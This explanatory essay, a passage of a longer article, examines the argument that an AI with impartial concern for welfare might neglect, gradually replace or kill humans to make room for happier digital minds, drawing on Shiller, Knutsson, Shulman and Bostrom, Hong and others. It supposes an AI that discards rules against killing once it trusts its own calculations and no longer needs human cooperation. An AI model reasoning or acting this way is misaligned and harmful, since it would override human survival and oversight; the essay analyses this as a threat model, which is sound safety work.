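# Would an AI that cares impartially about welfare replace humans with more efficient minds?

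## What the argument says and the ideas it rests on

AI safety studies how advanced AI systems could do serious harm and how people might prevent it. The field's best-known extinction scenarios involve AIs that care nothing for people, but a smaller body of work considers an AI that cares about welfare in general and gives humans no special priority. In rough outline, the argument starts with an AI that may pick up some care for people by learning from human writing. If it then thinks about why people matter, it may decide that the important thing is how well lives go, regardless of who lives them. Computers may one day run minds that are happier than humans and need far fewer resources. An AI that aimed for the largest possible total of happiness would then have reason to spend its resources on those minds, leaving little or nothing for humans.

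Writers have used this idea for different purposes. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, gave an early version as a warning against programming any simple moral theory into a very powerful machine. The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argued that humanity ought to make way for artificial successors. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, treats that conclusion as grounds for rejecting the moral theory that leads to it, and attacks the theory's influence inside AI companies.

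### Welfare, sentience and digital minds

Welfare is how well a being's life goes for that being. A dog with an abscessed tooth has less welfare than it will a week after a vet pulls the tooth. Philosophers also use the words "well-being" and "utility", and the online textbook chapter *Introduction to Utilitarianism* notes that these usually mean the same thing. Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists of. Hedonists say it is pleasant experience minus unpleasant experience, and desire theorists say it is getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists include goods such as knowledge and friendship, whose value doesn't depend entirely on how one feels about them.

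Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A mouse in a trap has it and the trap does not.

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware, and the argument assumes a sentient one. An example would be a program that reproduces the workings of a person's brain closely enough to have the same experiences, such as headaches. We don't know whether such a mind is possible. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in digital-minds research, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The median estimate was a 90% probability that computers with subjective experience are possible in principle. People who study digital minds may be more inclined than most to believe they are possible. The estimate also doesn't address whether anyone will build one, or whether its life would be good.

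### Adding welfare up

The other ideas concern what makes one outcome better than another. Welfarism is the view that only differences in welfare can do this. If the last copy of a symphony burns, and nobody would ever have played or heard it, a welfarist thinks the outcome is no worse.

*Types of Utilitarianism*, by Chappell and co-authors, defines impartiality as the view that a given quantity of welfare is equally valuable no matter whose it is. An hour of toothache counts the same whether a stranger or one's own child has it. Impartial concern for welfare applies this view to every being that has welfare, including sentient software and beings who do not exist yet.

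Total utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that yields the largest sum of welfare. Improving five lives is then five times as good as improving one life by the same amount. An act can raise the sum by making existing people happier or by creating new people with good lives. On person-affecting views, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone, so creating new people with good lives does not in itself make an outcome better. A couple who decide against a third child, for example, have deprived nobody of anything.

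### The six steps

With these terms the argument goes as follows. A different kind of evidence bears on each step.

1. An AI has some concern for humans. Experiments on today's language models bear on this, though a model's answers to a questionnaire may be a poor guide to what a later system does with real power.
2. On reflection, it comes to value welfare or sentience wherever it occurs. Here the evidence is mostly argument about how values change when their owner examines them, since nobody has yet watched a mind far beyond human ability do it.
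3. It adds welfare up, and it counts beings it could create. Formal theories of population value make plain what an agent commits itself to by adding, and experiments can check whether a model adds at all.
4. Digital minds yield more welfare per unit of resources than humans do. Engineers can estimate the resources; the welfare depends on unsettled questions about consciousness.
5. Nothing else in the AI's values protects existing humans. Thought experiments bring out what people value besides welfare, and tests on models can look for the same values there.
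6. It has the power to act on this. Measurements and forecasts of AI capability are what count, and moral philosophy has nothing to contribute.

The arithmetic in the middle is short. Suppose a human life uses $c_h$ units of resources and contains welfare $w_h$, while a digital life uses $c_d$ and contains $w_d$. An AI with $R$ units to spend chooses a number of humans $n_h$ and a number of digital minds $n_d$ so as to maximize

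$$n_h w_h + n_d w_d \quad \text{subject to} \quad n_h c_h + n_d c_d \le R.$$

Both expressions are linear, so the best plan gives everything to whichever kind of mind produces more welfare per unit of resources. Humans get nothing even if digital minds are only 1% more efficient. This result depends on the linearity. If the billionth copy of the same blissful afternoon were worth less than the first, the best plan might be a mixture that includes humans.

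Step 1 is not logically necessary. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine an unstoppable genie that will enforce, throughout the universe, whatever moral principles someone gives it. Given hedonistic utilitarianism, the genie uses all available resources to fill the universe with identical copies of the smallest possible mind, each running an endless loop of the most pleasurable experience there is. The genie never cared about humans; someone gave it the theory directly. Step 1 gives a reason to think that an AI could produce the same outcome even if nobody designed it to.

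Some of the people most worried about AI reject this step. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a web supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares list ways in which a slight concern for people could go wrong. In one, an AI decides that all life forms count nearly equally as "people" and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They offer this as an illustration, but they expect that AIs will never get far enough toward caring about people for this to be the problem.

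The genie's tiny minds also depend on a particular theory of welfare. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considers what an AI would make if it accepted hedonism, and calls it "hedonium", matter arranged to produce the most pleasure. Such an AI would leave out any faculty that pleasure does not require, perhaps including memory, perception and language, and might simulate little more than reward circuitry. An AI with an objective-list theory would have reason to build minds with friends and projects. But in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that digital minds could be far better than humans at turning resources into welfare on a wide range of popular theories. They call such a mind a "super-beneficiary", which the philosopher Robert Nozick called a "utility monster". If they are right, the choice of theory affects what would replace humans much more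 than whether anything would.

Step 3 is weak if the AI holds a person-affecting view. Such an AI would see no gain in creating happy minds, so step 4 would give it no reason to act. The argument can avoid this problem if companies or governments have already created many digital minds, because outcomes can then be better for those minds. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the complications from person-affecting principles then no longer apply, and an AI that adds up only the welfare of existing beings may still favor the digital ones.

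### Respect for existing agents

Step 5 claims that something is absent, which is hard to establish. If the claim is false, what is present is most likely respect for existing agents, which means caring that beings who already exist get what they themselves want. This respect is easily confused with impartial concern for welfare because the two lead to much the same conduct in ordinary life.

Impartial concern for welfare can conflict with respect for existing agents. For example, five thousand people might live on an island and want to go on living there. An AI could kill them painlessly and use the island's ground and sunlight to run fifty million digital minds, each as happy as an islander, that it could not run anywhere else. Impartial concern for welfare favors killing the islanders, because five thousand good lives would end early but fifty million would begin. Respect for existing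 agents favors leaving them alone, because they want to live and the digital minds don't exist, so they have no wants to respect.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy*, illustrates the attitude with a case about aliens who don't want to be killed. For a nice agent, that is in itself a reason not to kill them, even if there are reasons on the other side. The agent doesn't first need to work out how much welfare the aliens produce. It would also respect digital minds as soon as someone switched them on, so the attitude is not a prejudice in favor of biology.

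An AI's fondness for humans could protect them too. Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, observes that horses outlasted their economic usefulness because some humans enjoy having them around. For fondness to protect humans, an AI would have to enjoy having them around more than it enjoyed whatever it could make from the same atoms. Impartial concern for welfare doesn't guarantee this, because humans lose that same comparison at step 4.

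A utilitarian might reply, correctly, that utilitarians don't kill people to increase total welfare. *Types of Utilitarianism* explains why. Nearly all utilitarians hold that people should follow familiar rules such as "don't kill", because working out consequences case by case is so prone to error. It is less clear how far this reasoning applies to an AI. An AI might keep the rule for the same reason, or out of habit learned from human writing. But the reason applies to those who calculate poorly, so an AI that trusted its own calculations could conclude that it no longer needed the rule.

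### What would happen to humans

The argument has two conclusions, one much weaker than the other. The weaker one is that humans would be a negligible part of the total welfare the AI cares about. If it could fill other star systems with minds, nothing that happened to eight billion people would change that total much. This does not imply that the AI would harm anyone, but it may fail to notice if people come to harm.

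The strong conclusion is that the AI has a reason to replace humans, because the land, energy and matter that keep them alive would produce more welfare if used for something else.

There are three possible outcomes for humans. The first is neglect, in which they get no resources. According to Shulman and Bostrom, simple utilitarianism implies that a world that already contains super-beneficiaries should transfer everything to them and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful. The second is gradual replacement, in which humans have fewer children or none while other beings take their place. The third is forcible replacement, in which the AI kills humans to make room.

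| Conclusion or outcome | Steps it needs |
|---|---|
| Humans are a negligible case | 2 and 3, with room for vastly more minds than there are humans |
| The AI has a reason to replace humans | 2, 3 and 4; the reason is decisive only if 5 holds as well |
| Neglect | 2 to 5, and control of the resources that humans live on |
| Gradual replacement | 2, 4 and a weaker form of 3; 5 for future generations only; influence may be enough in place of 6 |
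| Forcible replacement | 2 to 5 without exception, and enough power under 6 to overcome resistance |

The case for gradual replacement needs the weakest assumptions, as Shiller's paper shows. He relies on the principle that people should greatly improve the welfare of future generations when this requires comparatively little sacrifice from them, even if doing so changes who those generations are. The principle involves comparing possible successors and preferring the better-off ones, much as some ethicists say parents should choose the child with the best prospects. One can accept it without counting every additional happy being as a gain. Shiller rules out force and suicide, and suggests that each human generation could be smaller than the last, living comfortably with artificial companions. He is addressing humans who would choose this for themselves. An AI that wanted the same result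 while respecting existing people would have to take into account that many of them want grandchildren.

On the linear sum, every year in which humans occupy resources loses welfare that more efficient minds could have had, so a strict maximizer that faces no threat has a reason to replace humans by force rather than wait. But a war would destroy resources, so an AI that expected one might lose less by waiting.

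### How this differs from indifference

An AI that cared about nobody could also leave humans with nothing. Soares describes one that, without needing to attack anyone, encloses the sun to collect its energy, after which the Earth freezes. People on Earth would find this hard to distinguish from neglect by an AI that cares impartially about welfare. But the indifferent AI gives human welfare no weight, whereas the impartial one gives it full weight and neglects humans because it can achieve more welfare elsewhere.

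Whether the two futures are equally bad depends on the theory under dispute. A total utilitarian would consider a galaxy of unfeeling machines a waste but a galaxy of happy minds a great success, even if it contained no humans. AI Frontiers reports that Bostrom's former research center at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, sometimes used "x-risk" for threats to Earth-originating intelligent life, including AIs, and "hx-risk" for threats to humans in particular.

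The difference also affects what counts as a safeguard. The obvious remedy for indifference is to make the AI care about the welfare of sentient beings, and a model that shows concern for its users, for farm animals and perhaps for other AIs gives some evidence that the remedy has worked. But step 2 of the argument starts from that same concern.

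## Thought experiments about replacing people with happier beings

Well before AI safety was a field, philosophers were debating whether happier beings could justify the loss of less happy ones, mostly to test utilitarianism. They describe a case in which doing something dreadful to people produces the most total welfare, and ask whether readers can believe that the act is right, as utilitarianism implies. A reader who can't believe it probably values something besides welfare, so these cases bear mainly on step 5 of the argument.

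### From the utility monster to Suboptimal Earth

Robert Nozick's utility monster, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), gains far more welfare from whatever other people give up than those people lose. *Robert Nozick Utility Monsters and Experience Machines* (2019), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, puts the case in terms of income, saying that if some people got enough happiness from spending, everyone else should give them their money. Suppose a bowl of rice gives a hungry villager one unit of welfare and gives the monster a thousand. Under total utilitarianism, the monster should get that bowl and the next one too, and the villagers starve unless the monster starts to gain much less from each bowl.

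A utilitarian can reply that no utility monster exists, meaning no being that gains far more from resources than others lose by giving them up. This is a reasonable reply about humans, because a tenth bowl of rice does little for anybody. It fails if someone builds what Shulman and Bostrom call super-beneficiaries, which are minds that get much more welfare from the same resources than humans do. A person-affecting view, which gives no weight to the benefit of creating new happy beings, doesn't help either, because the monster already exists when the resources are handed out.

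In the first edition of *Practical Ethics* (1979), Peter Singer claimed that some beings are "replaceable". One may kill such a being painlessly if one also creates another whose life will contain at least as much good as the rest of the dead one's life would have. Singer meant this only for beings that aren't aware of themselves as having a future. These include some animals and, as he later accepted, human fetuses and newborns. Many people have reviled him for that conclusion. He meant to exempt persons because they want to go on living.

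In *Are Animals – and Persons – Morally "Replaceable"?*, Jeff McMahan (2025) traces what happened to that exemption. The legal philosopher Herbert Hart had asked why, if other people's preferences can outweigh a person's desire to live, new preferences that are created and then satisfied can't outweigh it too. Singer answered with a "debit view", on which creating a desire is a debit that satisfying it only cancels, so there is no more reason to create one than to make yourself thirsty because you have plenty of water.

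McMahan objects that if satisfying a desire only cancels a debt, no life would be worth starting, because satisfied desires could never make a life good and frustrated ones would make it bad. Singer avoided that result by adding a second kind of value, found in pleasure, love or knowledge whether or not anybody wanted them beforehand. But he then has to say how the two kinds trade off. If enough pleasure can make up for a new child's frustrated desires, enough pleasure in new lives can also make up for an existing person's frustrated desire to live. If no amount can, having children is wrong, since every child will have some frustrated desires.

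An AI that measured welfare by satisfied desires would face the same difficulty. Even if it gave great weight to the human wish to live, a large enough number of newly created, contented minds would outweigh it.

Simon Knutsson's *The World Destruction Argument* (2019) describes a case called Suboptimal Earth, in which someone can kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth, and replace them with genetically modified animals, brains in vats or sentient machines. Doing so would increase the future sum of welfare, possibly only slightly, so total utilitarianism implies that it would be right. The theory implies the same in a companion case, Suboptimal Paradise, where the victims live in a world that no longer contains any suffering. It would also support killing the replacements if someone later designed slightly better ones.

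Knutsson's main aim is to defend negative utilitarianism, the view that the only thing to aim at is as little suffering as possible, rather than to refute total utilitarianism, which he calls traditional utilitarianism. Since the 1950s philosophers have dismissed negative utilitarianism because it seems to require painlessly killing everyone, given the chance, since that would end suffering. Many of those critics preferred traditional utilitarianism. Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism has the same problem, and he quotes the philosopher Dale Jamieson describing it in 1984. He says academic writers have barely mentioned Jamieson's "Replacement Argument" since, though they still cite the argument against negative utilitarianism.

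Knutsson also describes cases in which traditional utilitarianism favors killing and negative utilitarianism opposes it. Suppose the world will contain 100 units of happiness and 60 of suffering, and that killing and replacing everyone would yield 1,000 of happiness and 900 of suffering. The balance rises from 40 to 100, so a traditional utilitarian must favor the killing. A negative utilitarian must oppose it, because suffering increases fifteenfold. Knutsson adds that killing to prevent harm is among the least objectionable kinds of killing. People accept it when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots an attacker, but there are no such familiar examples of killing to create extra happiness. He has a stake in the comparison, since he believes that positive welfare does not exist, but one can accept the comparison without sharing that belief.

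In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Thomas Metzinger (2017) imagines a superintelligence that fully respects human values and that humans recognize as a better moral reasoner than themselves. It discovers that sentient creatures suffer much more than they notice, because evolution gave them an "existence bias", a drive to keep living whatever the facts. It also infers from people's behavior that they care more about preventing suffering than about adding happiness. Since nobody suffers from not existing, it decides that the kindest course is for life on Earth to end peacefully.

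Metzinger presents this as a tool for thinking, attaches no probability to it, and grants that the premise about hidden suffering might be false. In his story, nothing replaces the humans, and efficiency is not a consideration. So an AI's decision about humans could depend heavily on how it weighs suffering against happiness. If it gives suffering enough weight, it may want humans to die out and still build no digital minds.

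### Shiller's case for making way

Shiller's argument for replacement is much gentler than any of these and harder to dismiss. Shiller assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, so that they fall in love, write novels and feel joy. He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out what makes human lives go badly. Evolution selected for survival rather than welfare, and left people with aging bodies, desires they can't satisfy and a good deal of cruelty.

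The moral part of the argument begins with Shiller's Future Nonmaleficence Principle, which most people already believe. It forbids improving our own welfare when future generations would lose far more than we gain, even if the choice changes who those generations are. The principle has to cover such choices because large policies affect who meets whom and which children they have. Burning coal for a century still seems wrong, even though most victims of the warmer climate would never have existed otherwise.

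Shiller then turns to the principle on which his case for replacement rests, the Future Beneficence Principle, which requires comparatively small sacrifices for large gains to future generations. Someone who accepts the ban on harming but not this duty to benefit has to explain why the two differ, and Shiller considers several explanations. One is that doing harm is worse than allowing it, a distinction he considers suspect in general. Another is that intending a result differs from merely foreseeing it, but neither principle mentions intentions. A third is that lowering people's welfare is worse than failing to raise it. But choices about the far future determine which of several possible populations will exist, some better off than others, rather than raising or lowering anyone's welfare. He also argues that almost any policy with large effects on the far future will have some bad ones,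 so counting only the harms would rule out nearly every such policy.

The argument's weak point is the baseline for judging whether a choice makes the future worse. A critic could say that history is already on some course, which we must not worsen but needn't improve. Shiller answers in a footnote that no such baseline exists when the future depends on the choice in question. That seems right for a decision as large as whether humanity continues, but less convincing for people who simply go on having children as their parents did.

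His conclusion, the Artificial Replacement Thesis, is that once we can design creatures whose lives are significantly better than human lives and who use resources more efficiently, we should engineer our own extinction and devote the resources to them. He thinks a stronger thesis, which covers all animal life on Earth, is about as plausible.

One of the three objections Shiller answers is that imperfection is good for us, because a life without obstacles would be shallow. He agrees about obstacles but replies that designers could include them. He argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had given humans just the right amount of misery, and that nobody teaches their children to mismanage money so that they will value solvency more later. This reply works if we accept his first assumption.

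Another objection is that we could perfect humans instead. Shiller thinks it would probably be easier to start from scratch than to repair a body that wasn't designed to be repaired. Even perfected humans would need food and living space, and artificial minds might need much less of both. That part of the reply depends entirely on step 4, so it is only as good as the estimates of the resources needed to run digital minds.

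The last objection is that humans add to the diversity of the world, as pandas do. He replies that artificial beings could differ from one another more than humans do, that humans have been terrible for natural diversity, and that it may be unfair to create worse-off beings for the sake of variety. He concedes that a token number of humans could live on in small communities. He argues that if the species has value in itself, it hardly matters whether there are thousands of us or billions.

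Shiller rules out force and suicide throughout, so replacement has to be gradual. He doesn't claim that anyone should stop others from having children, and he leaves open whether refusing to be replaced would be wrong. He calls replacement "the good and decent thing" for the species to do. He also expects some readers to treat the argument as a *reductio*, in which an absurd conclusion discredits the premises.

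McMahan's criticism of Singer provides another reason why gradual replacement has better support than the killing cases. Singer had appealed to Derek Parfit's work on choices between possible people. Parfit held that the reason to have a child who will live to 80, instead of a different child who would live to 60, is as strong as the reason to save a 60-year-old who would then live to 80. The same number of people exist either way. But if the choice is between saving a 20-year-old, who would then live to 80, and creating a new person who will live to 60, hardly anyone thinks the reasons are equally strong, even though each option adds sixty years of life. Choosing artificial children instead of human ones resembles Parfit's case, whereas killing and replacing someone resembles the choice between saving a person and creating one.

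### Would an impartial AI keep to gradual replacement?

Shiller's limit depends on the phrase "comparatively low cost to ourselves", which lets humans give their own lives and comfort some priority over a better future. An AI with impartial concern for welfare would have no "ourselves" to favor. It would give full weight to the deaths of living humans, then compare that loss with the gains to their successors. Shiller is also restrained by the wishes of existing people and perhaps by a right to reproductive autonomy. These considerations rest on respect for existing agents, so an AI that cared only about welfare could accept his argument without its limit.

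Gradual replacement would also be slow. If each human generation were half the size of the last, eight billion people would take 33 generations, or about a thousand years, to dwindle to one. If everyone stopped having children tomorrow, humanity would die out in a little over a century. How much welfare a strict maximizer would lose by waiting depends on what other resources it has, and leaving a small share for humans might reduce the total very little. But if waiting loses any welfare, the AI needs some reason to wait, which could come from values other than welfare or from the practical consequences of killing.

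### Rights against being killed

The simplest reply is that people have a right not to be killed, and that extra happiness elsewhere doesn't cancel it. McMahan reaches this view after trying to do without such a right. In his view, the strength of a being's interest in continuing to live depends on how good its future would be and how closely its present mind is connected to its future one. Persons therefore have a very strong interest in continuing to live, and the reason to respect it is stronger than the reason to create a new life with the same amount of good in it. But on this account alone, killing one person would still be justified if it allowed enough happy people to exist. McMahan says that this is among his reasons for rejecting every form of utilitarianism, and he adds a constraint against killing that holds even when killing would produce more good.

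McMahan doesn't think the constraint is absolute. He thinks replacing a person might be permissible in extreme conditions, and he is content if those conditions never arise in practice. That is reasonable for human beings, but not very reassuring about an AI that could fill a galaxy with happy minds, because its conditions would be about as extreme as possible.

A better version of the constraint would allow only the prevention of harm to override it. Many people who would kill one person to save a million would refuse to kill one person to *create* a million, since the million come to no harm if nobody creates them. Under this version, the number of possible happy minds makes no difference. The constraint could still give way once digital minds exist. If a billion of them would die without the electricity that keeps a town alive, taking that electricity would prevent harm to them, so the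 constraint might not protect the town.

A right against being killed rules out forcible replacement, and presumably blocking the sunlight people need to live. But even a strong version of this right doesn't forbid an AI from persuading people to have fewer children, or from declining to help them when they need it. Utilitarians will also ask what grounds the right, if not welfare, and defenders of rights have never had an answer that utilitarians accept.

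### Cohen on keeping what already exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen objected to replacement itself, whether or not it involves killing. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing Conservatism*, defends a bias toward keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could take their place. He knew that conservatives therefore "sacrifice value in order not to sacrifice things that have value", as quoted on the blog Philosophy, et cetera (2008).

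Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, explain Cohen's view with a story about Michelangelo, who carves *David* from a unique block of stone and later realizes that he could use the same stone for an even more beautiful *Eve*. Everyone agrees that *Eve* would be better, but on Cohen's view Michelangelo should leave *David* alone, because it matters as the particular thing it is, not merely for how much beauty it contains. Pugh and colleagues note that the same reasoning could favor extending the lives of existing people over replacing them with a new generation.

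If humanity is itself a particular valuable thing with a history, this reply also counts against gradual replacement, which a right against being killed does not. It is also at least a partial objection to Shiller's token population. Keeping a few thousand people in a reserve would preserve the species, but arguably not the valuable thing that humanity is, just as keeping a foot of Michelangelo's *David* would not preserve the statue.

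Critics have offered several ways to explain the intuition without Cohen's principle:

- Pugh and colleagues change the story. Michelangelo has only just finished *Eve* when he thinks of something better still. Destroying *Eve* now seems much less bad, so perhaps what protects *David* is its long history with its admirers.
- *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) makes use of the same point. If historical significance is itself a source of value, someone who ranks outcomes by their total value can explain many of Cohen's cases by adding it to the total.
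- Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, begins from psychology. People become attached to the things in their lives, and it hurts to lose them.
- Philosophy, et cetera is blunter: love and attachment distort our preferences, often fortunately, and Cohen has promoted the distortion to a principle.

The explanation from history doesn't weaken the case for keeping humans, who have far more history than any newly created mind. Quigley's explanation is more dangerous to humans in this setting. Pain at losing humanity reduces welfare, so even a strict maximizer would count it. But nearly everyone attached to humanity is human, and an AI that killed all humans suddenly and painlessly would leave hardly anyone to feel the loss.

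Cohen's bias also has a limit. He accepted that if the replacement is good enough, one should go ahead with it, though with regret. Pugh and colleagues give the example of a family dog that is blind, deaf and in pain. So the bias rules out replacement in Suboptimal Earth where the gain is slight, but it may not rule out a future with a trillion times as much welfare.

### Williams and the human side

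Bernard Williams thought that humans need no justification for siding with humans. *The Human Prejudice* (2008) starts from the claim that the universe has no point of view. Humans are not important to it, and neither are rationality, sentience or anything else that philosophers propose as the basis of moral worth. Christopher Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) reconstructs the argument this way: those qualities matter because they matter to us, and being human matters for the same reason. Accepting those qualities as a basis for moral worth while rejecting being human is therefore no better justified than accepting both.

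Williams then imagines aliens who are wiser and better than we are, and who conclude that the universe would be better off without us. *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), by the advocacy group Speaking of Research, quotes the only question Williams thought then remained: "Which side are you on?" Someone who believes in impartial reasons might feel obliged to collaborate with the aliens. Williams thought it made perfect sense to resist out of loyalty to one's species, much as people resist a power that wants to absorb their culture.

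The obvious objection to loyalty to our own species is that racists appeal to loyalty to their own race. Singer calls such loyalty a tribal instinct and says we should side with whoever does what is right. If a fair-minded and farsighted judge found that removing our species was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, Singer would accept the verdict, though he thinks the case far-fetched. His example involves preventing misery, whereas Suboptimal Earth requires only a little extra happiness. Julian Savulescu argues that species is as arbitrary as race, since it comes down to chromosomes and who can breed with whom.

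Grau defends Williams on both counts. He argues that racists have usually either given no reasons for discriminating or given bad ones, such as claims about intelligence, that turn out to be false when checked. People openly give "It's a human being" as a reason, and it doesn't depend on any such claim. "Human" here is the everyday idea, with its associations of shared life, and has little to do with chromosomes. Savulescu imagines us discovering that half the population is made of silicon, and says that we wouldn't much care, so species can't matter. Grau agrees that we wouldn't care, but says this is because we would still think of those people as human. If Grau is right, loyalty of Williams's kind might extend to a digital copy of one's neighbor, though probably not to a machine running the same blissful second forever.

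McMahan, who was Williams's doctoral student, gives a more damaging answer in *Bernard Williams: A Reminiscence*. He allows that special relationships can give us stronger reasons to help someone, but argues that belonging to the same species is a very weak relationship, close to belonging to the same race and nothing like being someone's parent. He also argues that relationships affect our reasons to help far more than our reasons not to kill. My reason not to kill a stranger's child is hardly weaker than my reason not to kill my own. Although this answer damages Williams's argument, it helps humans, because an AI could also have a reason not to kill that doesn't depend on kinship.

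The comparison with racism is strong when humans want to give a digital mind's pain less weight because the mind isn't human, but much weaker when they only refuse to be killed. People of any race may resist a happier group that wants to kill them for their land, and nobody thinks them racist for it. Much of the appeal of Williams's alien story probably comes from self-defense, which doesn't depend on loyalty to a species.

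Williams's argument gives humans a reason to resist being replaced, but it doesn't give an AI a reason not to replace them. An AI that asked which side it was on might side against humans. According to Grau, Williams held that a person's reasons must connect with what that person already cares about, or could come to care about after thinking it through. On that account, an AI that had picked up loyalty to humans from human writing would have a reason to spare them, but an AI that hadn't might have none.

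### Trust, cooperation and overwhelming power

A consequentialist can oppose killing in ordinary life without appealing to rights or loyalty, because other people stop trading with killers, hide things from them and join forces against them. Knutsson agrees that utilitarians of both kinds have strong tactical reasons to compromise and accommodate what other people want. He also thinks it plausible that the best route to advanced AI, by traditional utilitarian standards, is careful and peaceful, because a botched takeover could forfeit vast amounts of welfare or even produce vast suffering.

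This reply works only if others can act on their distrust. A merchant who cheats loses customers, but an AI that can run the mines, factories and power stations itself, and that no human can stop, loses nothing it needs when people distrust it. The reply therefore gets weaker as the AI becomes more powerful. While the AI still needs people, its good behavior is hard to interpret, since an AI that valued people's lives and one that merely needed their help would both keep their promises.

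Some practical reasons might still apply. The AI could have rivals of similar strength, or it might not be sure that it has really won. Knutsson describes a stranger reason, which draws on work by Caspar Oesterheld. In a very large universe, there may be many agents who reason much as this AI does but want different things. If the AI disregards what others want, that is evidence that these agents will do so too, including in ways that it would hate. It can't cause them to behave better, but on some theories of rational choice it should count the evidence anyway. The AI's power over humans doesn't weaken this argument, but the argument depends on a disputed decision theory and on guesses about distant agents that nobody can check.

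Utilitarians usually advise people to follow rules, and they extend this advice to character by saying that good people should make killing unthinkable for themselves. Knutsson raises three objections to relying on this. First, the theory still implies that the killing would be right, whatever a well-trained person would do. Second, the best character to have may differ from person to person, and for a dictator or a corporate leader it might include a readiness to kill when the stakes are vast. Third, if the theory recommends explicit calculation anywhere, it will do so where the stakes are highest. The last two objections apply more strongly to an AI deciding what to do with a planet than to any dictator, because the stakes are higher.

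### What intuitions about these cases can establish

Nearly everyone who reads about Suboptimal Earth thinks the killing would be wrong, but it is less clear what they are reacting to. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction, Would That Be So Bad?*, Émile Torres (2025) separates "Going Extinct", the process with its deaths and suffering, from "Being Extinct", the state of the world afterward. Almost everybody agrees that a violent process would be bad, including most people who think the world would be better without humans. Suboptimal Earth combines the process and the result, so readers may be horrified only by the killing. Shiller's version has no killing, so readers who are appalled by Suboptimal Earth but only wistful about Shiller's last generation were objecting mostly to the killing.

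Some utilitarians think the horror is no evidence at all. One is Torbjörn Tännsjö, whose view Knutsson (2017) reports in an online appendix cut from the published paper. Tännsjö holds that a doctor ought to kill one healthy patient if the organs would save five others and there were no bad side effects. He attributes the contrary intuition to an evolved reluctance to kill with one's own hands, and thinks it makes no moral difference whether a killing involves physical force. That explanation fits the doctor's case better than it fits Suboptimal Earth, where the killer might only have to press a button and most readers still object.

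Another worry is that nobody can picture the numbers involved, so people may be bad at judging whether a trillion blissful lives are worth eight billion deaths. Knutsson responds with a smaller case, in which the newcomers are as happy as ordinary people and not especially numerous, and the gain in welfare is small. Most people would presumably still call the killing wrong. The smaller case is therefore good evidence that people value something besides total welfare, but it is weak evidence of how much welfare they would give up to protect it, because judging large gains again requires picturing large numbers.

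A thought experiment can't force anyone to give up a theory. Grau asks what to do when "one person's reductio is another person's courageous biting of the bullet", and doubts that argument will ever settle the disagreement between people like Williams and people like Singer. An AI could side with either. It might pick up human intuitions about killing, which appear throughout the writing it learns from. But that writing also contains *Practical Ethics* and Shiller's paper, along with plenty of advice to distrust one's intuitions.

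## How formal theories of population value rank humans against digital minds

A population axiology is a theory that ranks outcomes containing different beings or different numbers of beings. Total utilitarianism includes the simplest one, on which more total welfare is always better. Philosophers have built many others, often because they couldn't accept some conclusion of the simplest one, and an AI that learned its ethics from human writing might hold any of them. If the case for replacing humans worked only under the simplest axiology, an AI could avoid that conclusion by holding one of many other respectable theories.

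In *Group prioritarianism* (2024), the philosopher Frank Hong works through the main theories that count only welfare and finds that nearly all of them favor replacing humans with digital minds. He assumes from the start that replacing humanity would be wrong, then looks for a theory of welfare that supports this conclusion. He wants welfarists, and not just people who believe in rights, to have grounds for opposing replacement, because welfarists who thought it was obligatory could be a danger to humanity.

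### Replacing one human at a time

Hong stipulates that the resources that sustain one happy human could instead sustain ten digital minds, each with 100 times the human's welfare. He sets aside doubts about whether digital minds have welfare. According to the principle he calls Beneficent Replacement, replacing a happy human with ten such minds makes any population better if everything else stays the same.

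Beneficent Replacement applies again after each swap. If we start with 100 humans, one swap leaves 99 humans and 10 digital minds, which is better. A second leaves 98 humans and 20 digital minds, which is better still. After 100 swaps there are 1,000 digital minds and no humans. "Better than" is transitive, meaning that if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A. The population without humans is therefore better than the original and every mixture in between. Anyone who accepts transitivity and wants to keep even one human has to reject Beneficent Replacement.

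This chain involves no deaths because it only compares possible populations. Hong asks how to divide resources between digital minds and our descendants, so a theory can favor replacement here without the question of killing arising.

### Theories that add or average

Suppose 100 humans, each with a welfare of 1, are replaced one at a time, each by ten digital minds with a welfare of 100. On the total view, each swap removes 1 unit of welfare and adds 1,000. On the average view, the first swap raises average welfare from 1 to about 10, and the last brings it to 100. The two theories disagree in many other cases, such as whether to add a mildly happy person to a very happy world, but both favor replacement here because the digital minds are happier and more numerous than the humans.

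Prioritarianism looks more promising for humans, since it gives extra weight to those who are badly off. A prioritarian applies a concave function, one that rises more and more slowly, to each individual's welfare and then adds up the results. With a square root, the value of a population of $n$ beings is

$$O = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sqrt{w_i}.$$

The human contributes $\sqrt{1} = 1$. Each digital mind contributes $\sqrt{100} = 10$, so ten of them contribute 100. The discount shrinks the gain from a thousandfold to a hundredfold, but the swap is still a large improvement. Hong also considers an extreme version in which welfare above the best human level counts for nothing. Even then, ten minds at least as happy as the human are worth more than the human alone. Prioritarianism doesn't favor the human here because it gives priority to badly off beings who exist, and a human who is never created isn't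 badly off.

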